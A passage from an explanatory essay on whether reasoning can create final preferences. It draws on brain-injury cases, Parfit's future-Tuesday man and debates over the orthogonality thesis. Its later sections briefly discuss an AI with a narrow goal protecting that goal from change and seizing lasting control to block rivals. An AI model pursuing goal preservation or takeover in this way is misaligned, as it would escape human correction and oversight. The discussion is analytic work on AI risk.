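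The experimenters also recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from excitement or alarm. Healthy players' skin conductance began to rise before they drew from a risky deck. According to *Neurocomputational Nosology*, the patients responded normally to wins and losses but showed no such rise before drawing. So, unlike Ben, they were still affected by losing money when it happened.

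*Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* sets out three explanations that Bechara and his colleagues considered. The patients might be unusually attracted to rewards, insensitive to punishment, or insensitive to the future, whether good or bad. To choose between these, the experimenters made a version of the task in which losses came at once and rewards came later. The good decks had larger immediate losses, but their delayed rewards more than made up for them. A player who chased rewards or ignored punishments should do well in this version, but the patients again preferred the bad decks, which left insensitivity to the future as the remaining explanation.

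The game cannot show where goals come from, because the experimenters supply one. *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version* notes that they tell players to win as much as possible or lose as little as possible. A patient who accepts that goal and still plays badly has failed to find a way to achieve it. This could be a failure of prediction, which is part of intelligence in the narrow sense.

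In 1997 Bechara's group reported that three of six patients could eventually explain which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. This suggests that what they knew did not guide their choices. Three patients is a small number, but the result parallels Elliot's case more directly than a low score alone.

### What the players knew

The same 1997 study became famous for claiming that healthy people start to choose well before they know why. The experimenters interrupted the game to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it. *Emotion-based learning* describes a "hunch" period in which healthy players had conscious but poorly formed impressions of the decks. If bodily signals were already guiding them, Damasio's hypothesis would explain their early good choices.

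Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued in 2004 that the questions were too vague to find out what players knew. They instead used a questionnaire, described in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, in which players rated each deck, gave reasons for the rating, and estimated things such as its average net result over ten cards. They found that players who chose well nearly always had enough conscious knowledge to do so.

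Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, tested players' knowledge after every ten cards and recorded their skin conductance. Learning followed the emergence of knowledge, not any difference in bodily response between good and bad decks. In *Performance Under Stress*, players in the unstressed group also knew enough after the first block of cards to choose well. That study does not rule out somatic markers. According to the study, regular questions about the decks may also make people think more analytically.

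These results weaken the case that healthy people need unconscious signals to play the game. But they do not explain the three patients who knew which decks were bad, and if anything make them more puzzling, because conscious knowledge seems to be enough for most people.

### Unlearning a good impression

Part of the answer may be the order of the cards. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* explains that the large losses in one of the bad decks come late, so the deck looks good at first. This is deck B, whose first eight cards pay $800, against $400 from deck D. The ninth pays another $100 but also carries the $1,250 loss, which takes the player's total from that deck to −$350. By then she has come to expect gains from deck B and has to unlearn that expectation, which psychologists call reversal learning.

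Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, found that ventromedial patients did badly at the card game largely because they had difficulty with reversal learning. When the researchers rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, these patients did about as well as healthy people. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, also did badly at the original game, but difficulty with reversal learning did not explain why.

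A person can have trouble with reversal learning and still care about money as much as anyone. She may even be able to say that deck B is bad and still favor it out of an older habit. So the card game is weak evidence that ventromedial patients have lost their values.

The game also fails to isolate one ability. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* lists poor results after damage to the amygdala and the striatum, which lie outside the frontal lobes. A patient can also do well at the game and still have problems with decisions, as did the man described in *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage*. E.L.'s injury was much like that of Gage, the nineteenth-century railway worker who became inconsiderate of other people after an iron rod went through his head, but E.L.'s character did not change in this way. His injury affected only one side of his brain, so the rest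 may have compensated.

Elliot's daily life is therefore better evidence than the card game. But he is only one patient, and a tumour and its removal can damage areas that serve several functions. *The Functional Neuroanatomy of Decision-Making* criticises the wider research because many of its patients had damage extending well beyond the ventromedial cortex.

### Patients who start almost nothing

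Elliot deliberated too much, but other patients hardly deliberate at all until somebody asks them to. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three people with brain damage from poisoning. The damage was mainly in the globus pallidus, which is part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to start and control actions. All three people had normal intellectual abilities and little or no difficulty moving, but they were inert unless someone stimulated them.

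Laplane and Dubois (2001) call the condition auto-activation deficit. They write that patients typically describe their minds as empty when nobody is stimulating them, but that they behave, think and feel normally when someone is.

The neurologist Michel Habib prefers an older name for the condition, athymhormia, from Greek words for feeling and impulse. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a professor of 60 who used to start work as early as three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and good food. Small strokes damaged the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. He still functioned at a high intellectual level, his memory was intact, and he could do some teaching as a matter of routine. But in seven years of appointments he never started a conversation. He would sit silently until the examiner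 asked the first question, answer it briefly and well, and explain that he had been thinking of nothing.

A 19-year-old woman with the same condition stayed on a village bench from morning until after sunset because her parents had left her there to rest. On another day she lay on a beach as the shade of her umbrella moved away, and she got severe sunburn. She presumably did not want to burn. Most people would consider the painful skin a problem, and she could have moved, but she did not.

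Like the General Problem Solver, the patients work on a problem when somebody supplies it, but the comparison has limits. Habib notes that prompting sometimes fails, and a patient, unlike a program, must be willing to cooperate to answer a question. Some drive can also remain. Two of Laplane's first three patients had repetitive behaviour resembling compulsions, and one patient with the syndrome felt an absolute necessity to count until he reached a multiple of nine.

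The professor also still distinguished better from worse. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said. He forced himself out of bed and ate on principle. So his belief that he ought to get up seems to have had some effect, unless old habit did the work. (Whether such a belief can motivate anyone by itself is a question that philosophers have argued over with the help of Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays.)

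Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer of 64, resembles Ben more closely. He showed no sign of needs or desires and never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without it. He ate dishes he had once disliked with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. If he really enjoyed them all equally, part of his value landscape had become flat, and his trouble was more than a failure to act on his preferences. But his illness had made his face nearly expressionless, so it was hard to judge how much he enjoyed his food.

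### Squeezing a handle for money

Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tried to separate ability, feeling and drive. They compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit, all with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides, with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication for it. In one task, participants were told how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, the amount of money they could win depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers measured skin conductance to see whether the money affected participants emotionally.

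The two groups responded similarly to instructions, so the patients with auto-activation deficit could control their grip. Their skin responses to the money were also similar to those of the Parkinson's group. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they did not vary their force with the amount at stake. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage disconnects action from the emotional evaluation of possible rewards.

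The result fits the professor's case well. He knew what he ought to do and was able to do it, but the prospect of doing it did not motivate him in the usual way. The result also helps to rule out laziness or weak muscles, since the same hand squeezed properly on request.

The evidence that the patients' feelings were normal is weaker than the evidence about their grip. With 13 people in each group, a simple comparison of skin responses would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four. Skin conductance also measures arousal, and a large sum can arouse people because it surprises them, even if they do not want it. Parkinson's disease often brings apathy too, so similar responses in both groups do not prove that either was normal.

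It is also unclear which connection the damage broke. In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007) used a similar task with healthy people and sometimes showed them the reward in a way that left them unable to report its amount. They still squeezed harder for larger amounts. Healthy people can thus respond to money without reasoning about it. The patients may have lost this automatic response, in which case the experiment on them is weak evidence about whether a considered judgement can lead to action.

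Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied a very apathetic patient with damage to the globus pallidus on both sides. Using eye movements instead of grip force, they found that the patient's decisions were insensitive to reward. A drug that acts on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, reversed this. The drug can hardly have taught the patient that rewards are worth having, so the patient had probably kept the knowledge needed to respond to them. This is good evidence that drive can return without new reasoning, though it comes from one person.

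### Whether the damage removed only drive

The professor's intelligence was described as intact, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, which requires patients to work out an unstated sorting rule, such as matching cards by colour, from being told whether each attempt is right or wrong. After 50 attempts he had not found the first rule. His inertia might explain this, because the test does not state the criterion as an ordinary question would, but impaired frontal function might also explain it. People with frontal damage often fail the test, and the basal ganglia have strong connections with the frontal lobes. When Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues scanned eight patients with basal ganglia damage, they found reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex even though the patients' intellect was largely intact.

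Laplane therefore thought that the basal ganglia normally activate the frontal cortex, and that the patients had lost this general activation. Habib thinks the damage interrupts a more specific circuit that turns feelings about an object into movement towards or away from it. If Laplane is right, the patients may have kept their preferences but stopped having the spontaneous thoughts that would bring those preferences to mind. Their inertia would then resemble that of someone asleep, who still has preferences but isn't acting on them.

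The case of a 58-year-old salesman partly supports Habib's view. After small strokes in his thalamus, which connects the basal ganglia with the cortex, he became indifferent to his business, visitors and gifts. At first he also had trouble with memory and abstract reasoning. Both recovered over twelve months but the indifference remained, so poor reasoning does not explain why he stayed in his armchair.

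Basal ganglia damage does not usually have such effects. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, a review of published cases, found abulia, or loss of initiative, in 28% of patients with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10% of those with damage to the lentiform nucleus, which includes the globus pallidus. Neurologists are more likely to publish striking cases than ordinary ones, so even these figures may be too high.

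These patients are evidence that the ability to solve problems is separate from the drive to start on them. They are much weaker evidence about where values come from, because all of them grew up with undamaged brains. Elliot had 35 years to learn what was worth wanting, and he could still recite much of it after his operation. We can't tell from his case whether reasoning helped him learn it.

People injured before they had learned much would make a better test. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence. Like Elliot, they made disastrous decisions, but unlike him they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions, and their answers to moral dilemmas were largely about avoiding punishment. Their intelligence had not been enough for them to learn what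 Elliot knew. Avoiding punishment did matter to them, but two cases cannot settle whether they lacked the feelings that would have made other people's interests matter too, or had trouble learning from experience more generally.

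## Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays: can reasoning produce a final preference?

Habib's professor thought he ought to get out of bed and forced himself to do it, but nobody can tell whether that belief or old habit moved him. Philosophers avoid this difficulty by inventing people and stipulating what goes on in their minds. Step 3 of the argument assumes that believing something to be good cannot by itself make a person want it. The best-known invented person for testing that assumption comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

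### An operation on Tuesday

The man is a hedonist who cares equally about the quality of his experiences on every future day except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone. But he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday, so he would book an agonising operation for next Tuesday to avoid a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

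Parfit calls this irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it to a milder one. He doesn't object to odd tastes. Some people love cold showers, and many hate the squeak of chalk but don't mind almost identical squeaks. But the Tuesday man chooses the pain that he himself finds worse. Someone might sensibly do that as a penance or to toughen herself, but he has no such purpose.

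The case is bizarre, so Parfit compares it with a more familiar attitude, caring less about pain that is further away. He imagines a man who gives full weight to the next twelve months and half weight to everything after them. This man would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now, which count as one and a half, over two weeks of pain 11 months from now. Most people discount the future more smoothly. In 1984 Parfit allowed that their attitude was perhaps defensible, but in *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995) he claimed that distance in time is no reason to postpone an ordeal if postponing it makes it worse. On that view, people who put off the dentist make a milder version of the Tuesday man's mistake.

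Perhaps his mistake is inconsistency. Suppose that on Monday he has an operation booked for Wednesday and pays £10 to move it to Tuesday, when it will hurt ten times as much. On Tuesday morning he starts to care, and pays another £10 to move it back. He could have foreseen that he would end up with the original booking and £20 less. As with the money pump, this gives him a reason to change something, but not necessarily his indifference, since he could instead tell the hospital on Monday to ignore anything he says on Tuesday.

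### Hume and Simon on what reason can do

David Hume would have found no mistake in the man's reasoning. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740) he argued that reasoning only traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, but knowing the sum doesn't make him want to pay it. Learning that one thing causes another won't move him either if he is indifferent to both.

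Hume also argued that a desire does not represent anything and so cannot be false. Thirst, unlike a map, does not depict anything that it could get wrong. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief, either that something exists or that some means will work. Fear of a burglar is unreasonable in this sense if the noise downstairs is the cat. He accepted that, on this view, preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. He thought people believe that reason moves them because some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that they feel like reasoning. A follower of Hume can say that ordinary concern for one's own future is a calm passion, and that the Tuesday man lacks it for future Tuesdays.

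Herbert Simon, who helped create the General Problem Solver, put the view in modern terms in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). He called reason "a gun for hire", able to serve any goal but not to choose one. He argued that every chain of inference needs premises and rules that it did not itself produce, and that premises about how things are cannot yield a conclusion about how they ought to be.

Simon was right that a conclusion about what ought to happen needs a premise of the same kind. But someone can accept such a premise without having the matching preference. The Tuesday man could accept that agony is bad on every day of the week and validly infer that he ought to choose Wednesday. Simon's argument does not settle whether he would then want to. Hume's argument settles it only if beliefs about what is worth wanting are as unable to motivate as beliefs about arithmetic, which his opponents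 deny.

### Parfit's reasons

Parfit replies to Hume that people have reasons for wanting and doing things as well as for believing them. In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), he distinguishes two kinds of theory about these reasons. On desire-based theories, a person has a reason to do something if it might help fulfil a present desire, or if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. On value-based theories, reasons come from facts that make something worth doing or wanting, such as what agony is like.

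On a desire-based theory, the man has no reason on Monday to choose the milder operation. It fulfils none of his present desires, he already knows the facts, and Parfit stipulates that no deliberation would change his mind. On a value-based theory, he has a strong reason to choose it, whatever he wants. Parfit thinks the value-based answer is plainly right, and that the two theories seem equally good only because most people want things that are worth wanting.

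The philosopher Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in 2009. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her two versions of the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests. On Monday he plots against his Tuesday self, who then tries to undo the plot. The two selves are almost two people sharing a body, so what looks like irrationality may be closer to cruelty. In the other version, the man remains indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy and imagines that he feels detached from his pain, like a monk walking on hot coals, which makes him seem much less irrational.

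Chappell objects that Indy hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so his preference may have nothing to do with the day. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer it was Tuesday. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. In one he will suffer intensely on a Tuesday while believing it is Wednesday, and in the other he will suffer moderately on a Wednesday. Indy either takes the Wednesday session, which shows that he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, or takes the Tuesday session and no longer seems sane.

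This is a good answer to the story about the monk. It leaves the pure case where it was, though, because Chappell appeals to intuition for the verdict that a truly Tuesday-indifferent man is irrational. A follower of Hume may share the sense that something is badly wrong with him and put it down to how strange his desires are. (Street also thinks that evolution explains why people have such intuitions, which causes wider trouble for Parfit's view.)

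Even if Parfit is right that the man is irrational, it does not follow that reasoning would cure him. Suppose he reads *Reasons and Persons*, agrees with all of it, and still books the operation for Tuesday. If that is possible, a true belief about reasons can leave a person's preferences unchanged. Step 3 is about what reasoning can make the man want, which is a separate question from what he has reason to want, the subject of Parfit's theory.

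Parfit's defenders can answer that a rational person responds to the reasons she recognises without needing an extra desire to do so. Lewis Carroll's 1895 story about Achilles and a tortoise suggests why. The tortoise accepts some premises but will not draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows. Then it asks for another premise about that one, and so on forever. To infer anything, a person needs a disposition to move from premises to conclusions, and that disposition cannot be another premise. Similarly, moving from "this is worth wanting" to wanting it may take a disposition that is not another desire.

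If people have such a disposition, step 4 is false, because reasoning could produce a final preference without starting from one. Ben could conclude that a dry bedroom is better than a flooded one and begin to want a dry one. This seems the most serious threat to the argument, and I know of no case that settles whether anyone has the disposition.

The disposition would still have to come from somewhere, such as evolution, upbringing or a designer. We would then need to explain the origin of a way of responding to reasons, rather than the origin of a first preference.

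### Ends that come with being an agent

Immanuel Kant held that rational beings must treat rational nature as an end in itself. Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) gives a modern version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective person can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it.
2. To answer, she needs a standard, which she takes from some description under which she values herself, such as mother, nurse or citizen.
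3. She can give up any one of these identities, but without any of them she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs some identity because she is human, in the sense of being a creature that reflects on its desires.
5. So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity.

Korsgaard then argues that the agent must value other people's humanity too. If the argument works, the regress of criteria stops at a standard that nobody chooses or can coherently reject.

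Step 5 is hard to accept as it stands. A gambler needs chips to bet, but he doesn't have to value them for their own sake. Korsgaard would reply that humanity is the source of the gambler's reasons, not a tool for acting on them. But it is still unclear why a person must value the source of her reasons.

Korsgaard argued against Parfit in 1989 that a person has to regard her later self as herself, because she has one body and most of what she does takes time. A man who starts a week's work on Monday relies on his Tuesday self to continue it, so he has a reason not to book a Tuesday operation that would ruin the work. But the argument gives him no reason to avoid agony that lasts one free afternoon and leaves him fit by evening, because that would not disrupt his plans.

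David Enoch made a more general objection in his 2006 paper *Agency, Shmagency*. Suppose that trying to checkmate the opponent is part of what it is to play chess. Someone who moves the pieces without that aim is not playing chess, but he can ask why he should care whether he is. Likewise, if acting requires certain ends, someone who lacks them is not an agent. He could be a "shmagent", who does much the same things without those ends, and Enoch asks why anyone should prefer to be an agent.

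Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that nobody can quit being an agent the way a player can quit a game, because asking whether to be an agent and looking for reasons are themselves things that agents do. Enoch answered that being unable to quit doesn't show that a person has a reason to play well. For example, a prisoner forced to play chess every day may not care whether he wins.

Enoch's argument is stronger than Ferrero's if the aim is to justify an end, but Ferrero's point may be enough to explain where an end comes from. If every agent has some end just by being an agent, that would explain the origin of at least one final preference. Reasoning would still not have produced it, because the agent would have had it before she reasoned about anything, as in step 5 of the main argument.

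### What a fully rational person would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tried to explain a person's reasons by the desires she would have if she were fully rational, rather than the desires she happens to have. She has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual situation. For example, a squash player who has just lost badly may be so angry that he would hit the winner if he went over to shake hands. A fully rational version of him would be calm enough to shake hands, but would want the angry man to leave the court.

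Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well. Deliberating well includes making desires fit together under more general ones, much as a scientist brings scattered observations under a theory. Parfit's man wants to avoid future pain on every day except Tuesday. A general desire to avoid pain whenever it comes would cover those six days and add Tuesday. His new concern for Tuesdays would not be instrumental, because avoiding pain on a Tuesday is not a means to avoiding it on a Wednesday. If he can acquire that concern this way, reasoning can produce a new final preference, though he reaches it from desires he already had.

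However, making preferences more uniform does not always improve them. The man would be just as uniform if he stopped caring about pain on any day. Smith's defenders could say that he should reach uniformity with as few changes as possible, by caring about Tuesdays as he does about the other six days. But Parfit also describes a man who cares greatly about people within a mile of his home and very little about anyone further away. If 20,000 people live within that mile and about eight billion live outside it, the smallest change that makes his concern uniform is to care as little about his neighbours as he does about everyone else.

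Smith expected that fully rational people would converge on the same desires wherever they started. Critics reply that his account of rationality doesn't guarantee this, since people can start from different desires, learn the same facts and end up with different but coherent sets of desires. Smith later argued that an ideal agent must, simply as an agent, want to help and not to interfere with the use of rational capacities. That would secure some convergence, but Enoch's question arises again.

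### Revising ends without starting from none

John Dewey, whose account of inquiry begins with a felt difficulty, thought that people reason about ends all the time. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he wrote of "ends-in-view", aims that people form to deal with a particular difficulty and judge together with the means of reaching them. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and people then burn down a house whenever they want pork.

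The people in the tale are ridiculous because they value the pork without considering the houses they burn down to roast it. Once they consider the houses, they want pork that doesn't require burning one down, and some of them might decide that they can do without pork. But they care about the houses only because they already want somewhere to live. Dewey could accept this, since he thought that people start with impulses and habits. He denied that any end is permanently fixed, but step 5 doesn't require one to be.

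David Schmidtz describes a way of acquiring a final end that is harder to fit into the argument. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She concludes that going to medical school and becoming a surgeon would give her the career she wants, and she later pursues surgery as an end in itself. Schmidtz calls her wish to settle on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

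Surgery is more than Kate's means to having a career. A means loses its point once it has served its purpose, as a ladder does when the roof is finished. But Kate achieves her maieutic end when she settles on surgery, and that is when her work as a surgeon starts to matter to her. She adopted the goal because she needed one, but she pursues it for reasons that are about surgery. If a friend pointed out ten years later that dentistry would also count as a settled career, she would have no reason to switch.

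Kate cannot start to love surgery just by deciding to, any more than Ben can decide to mind a wet bed. She can only choose something she is likely to come to care about and then spend years doing it. A follower of Hume will say that those years, not her reasoning, produced the desire. That is partly right, but her reasoning determined how she spent them. If she had concluded that carpentry suited her better, she would probably have come to care about carpentry instead.

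Parfit would raise a different doubt. Suppose an eccentric offers Kate a fortune if she comes to care about counting blades of grass. The money gives her a reason to acquire this desire, but nothing about grass makes counting it worthwhile. Her need for a career might likewise give her a reason to start caring about surgery without showing that surgery is worth caring about. If so, Kate's reasoning can help cause a final preference without justifying it.

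Reasoning can therefore produce final preferences as well as instrumental ones. Kate's case does not refute Step 4, because she started with a wish to have something to pursue. Ben has no such wish, so he would never open the careers brochure.

### Could such a mind be highly intelligent?

Nick Bostrom uses Parfit's man in the 2012 paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal. He means intelligence in the narrow sense. He takes no position on whether the man is irrational, because someone who does not respond to some reasons could still plan very well. Whether such a mind is possible is therefore a separate question from whether it would be irrational.

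| View | Could a highly intelligent mind ignore future Tuesdays? | Would it be irrational? |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's followers | Yes | No, unless false beliefs are involved |
| Parfit | His example assumes so | Yes |
| Bostrom | Yes | No position |
| Moral realists who reject the thesis | No, or very unlikely | Yes |

Stuart Armstrong argues for a slightly narrower thesis in *General purpose intelligence*. He leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the agent. His argument for the rest starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which works with any goal. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a being with AIXI's powers and some goal G designing a machine to pursue G in our world. The best machine it could design would be a highly intelligent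 agent with that goal. If the being could design such an agent, then the agent is possible.

To deny the thesis, someone would have to name a goal G for which every such attempt must fail, whether by a designer with unlimited resources, a whole society working for a million years, or any possible course of training or evolution. Armstrong thinks nobody has made such a claim plausible. His argument has a small gap, because the machine that best serves G might not have G as its own goal. A hotel owner who wants only money, for example, may do best by hiring a cook who cares about food. Still, this falls far short of showing that no intelligent machine could have G.

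For machines of about human ability, Armstrong notes that human goals already vary widely, from those of saints to those of serial killers. He adds that a person with a gun to her head will work on almost anything, such as pushing buttons in a certain order, without becoming less able. A designer could put the gunman and the victim into one program. That program could serve a much wider range of goals, but the victim pushes the buttons only because she already wants to live.

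The same weakness affects an example in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them, so planning for paperclips takes no unusual kind of intellect. But the people in the example want the money, and the thesis is that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake. Arbital also states a stronger form of the thesis, that building an agent with a strange goal is no harder than pursuing the goal itself.

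Armstrong considers the idea that all superintelligent machines would end up with similar goals. He thinks it sounds plausible if one calls them "rational beings" and absurd if one calls them efficient algorithms, since nobody expects a chess program to start feeding the hungry once it plays well enough. The designers would also have goals of their own and would try hard to stop the machine's goals from drifting. That assumes they know how to give a machine a goal in the first place, which is less clear for machines that learn from examples. (Heylighen, for one, rejects the thesis for language models.)

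None of this shows that strange goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that minds with such goals are possible, but then rely on the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no connection. Where this happens, the criticism is fair, because a mind might be possible even if nobody would ever build it.

### Would a better reasoner see the mistake?

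Some moral realists, who hold that there are facts about what is worth wanting, expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover those facts and act on them. They compare the Tuesday man with a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution. We can imagine such a person, but would expect anyone who reasons well about everything else to get this right too.

The comparison fails on how people find their mistakes. Someone who rejects evolution will keep making bad predictions about fossils and about which bacteria survive a drug. The Tuesday man correctly expects agony on Tuesday, and his indifference never leads him to a false prediction, so he could not correct it as a scientist corrects a theory, by checking predictions against evidence.

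Realists can reply that people learn mathematics by thinking, not by checking predictions, and might learn facts about value in the same way. That is a reasonable hope if there are such facts, although people who reason carefully about value from different starting points do not obviously reach the same conclusions, as they usually do in arithmetic. Even a mind that learned the facts would need a disposition to want what it judges worth wanting, and realism alone does not supply one. Parfit could therefore be right about what everyone has reason to want even if some extremely clever minds never come to want it.

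### Minds too limited to separate beliefs from values

Another objection to the orthogonality thesis is that it separates what a mind believes too neatly from what it wants. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor calls her alternative the obliqueness thesis, because it places values at a slant to intelligence instead of at a right angle. An ideal reasoner could keep its probabilities and its scores in separate lists. But calculating with complete lists would take far too long in a complicated world, so real minds rely on shortcuts that mix the two.

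Even in a simple case, choices alone do not show which is which. Suppose Anna is deciding whether to put a tarpaulin on her roof, and doing nothing scores 0 in any weather.

| | Chance of rain | Score for the tarpaulin if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description of Anna | 0.5 | 8 | −2 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3 |
| Second description of Anna | 0.8 | 5 | −5 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3 |

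Both descriptions make the tarpaulin worth 3, and an observer could adjust the scores for Anna's other options so that the two descriptions always agreed. He then couldn't tell from her choices whether she expects rain or cares more about what happens when it rains. The ambiguity matters less to Anna, who can look at the forecast and notice which of her numbers it changes.

A more troubling version concerns the concepts people use to express their values. Someone might care about surviving and think that survival means keeping the same atoms. Then she learns that her body replaces most of its atoms, and that in physics it makes no sense to call one hydrogen atom "hers" but not an identical one. She has to decide what she cared about all along, and her old value may not determine the answer. Learning more has changed what she wants, or at least forced her to choose a new description of it.

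This is good evidence against the strong form of the thesis, since some goals will be awkward for a mind that understands the world well. It does not show that better thinking leads every mind to the same goals. The woman began by caring about survival, so it also does not show that thinking could give a goal to a mind that had none.

### The argument from selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, proposes a direction for the change. It argues that in a world where minds compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to beat those with a narrow goal. It accepts that a genius devoted to paperclips is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality.

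One reason is that keeping the goal takes effort. A mind devoted to paperclips must preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and keep translating between the two. It must also refuse self-improvements that would weaken its devotion. A rival that values greater ability directly has neither burden. The essay also gives the example of humans, who evolved to want status and to explore the next valley, and now build particle colliders.

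The obvious reply is that a mind devoted to paperclips would also pursue intelligence, because intelligence helps it make paperclips. The essay grants this, but doubts that the goal would survive repeated reflection and changes in how the mind sees the world. The goal might not survive, but the mind would have a strong reason to protect it, since a successor that stopped caring about paperclips would make fewer of them. The essay doesn't measure how hard it would be to translate the goal into a new view of the world, which might be very easy for a mind that has already mastered physics.

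The essay treats early victory as the strongest objection. A mind with a stupid goal needs to win only once if it can then prevent any rival from arising. The essay answers that keeping control forever would require ever more intelligence. But the mind would still be using that intelligence to serve its original goal, and there would be no rivals to punish it for keeping that goal.

Some critics said that the thesis concerns which minds someone could build, and that nobody claimed competition favours all goals equally. This is a fair description of the basic thesis, but less so of the views of people who treat strange goals as the likely outcome. Another reader noted that ants do extremely well without much intelligence, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might outcompete a few clever ones. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with people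 for control, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants can adapt.

The essay lists findings that would count against its forecast, such as increasingly capable models keeping their exact training goals as their understanding of the world changes. Until someone has evidence either way, the forecast is a reasonable guess about which goals would last. It has no bearing on whether the Tuesday man is irrational, because a preference can help a mind survive without being worth having.

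Even if the forecast is right, the winners would love intelligence because minds without that love had lost, not because reasoning had led them to it. Selection of this kind can also work on creatures that do not reason.

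## A bacterium in a sugar gradient: value from staying alive

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, has no nervous system and does no reasoning, yet it tends to end up where there is more sugar. If this counts as telling better from worse, something other than intelligence can supply the distinction. Biologists know in unusual detail how the bacterium gets there.

### Runs and tumbles

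*E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new, more or less random direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about a second, an average tumble lasts about a tenth of a second, and the cell swims at 20 to 60 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked individual cells in 1972. One cell, whose path appears in lecture slides from the Collège de France, made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds.

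Each run goes in a random direction, but the cell tumbles less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising, so its runs towards sugar last longer. Suppose that a cell can move only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and that its upward runs last 1.5 seconds on average and its downward runs one second. One run of each kind takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down. Including two tumbles of 0.1 seconds each, this takes 2.7 seconds, so the cell drifts upwards at about 3.7 micrometres per second.

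The cell compares the present concentration with that of the recent past. Comparing the concentration at its two ends would not help much, because a swimming cell meets more molecules at the front whichever way it goes, so every direction would seem to be an improvement. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed that a related bacterium, *Salmonella typhimurium*, makes this comparison over time. They suddenly changed the concentration of an attractant from one uniform level to another. There was no gradient to detect, but the bacteria tumbled after a decrease and swam unusually smoothly after an increase.

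Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, found that *E. coli* compares concentrations over about the past four seconds. It gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative weight, and responds to the difference. In a simplified example, the concentration is now c and has been rising by one unit per second. The average is c − 0.5 over the past second and c − 2.5 over the three seconds before that, so the difference is 2 whether c is 10 or 10,000. If the concentration had been falling at the same rate, the difference would be −2, and in a uniform solution it would be 0.

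### How the cell makes the comparison

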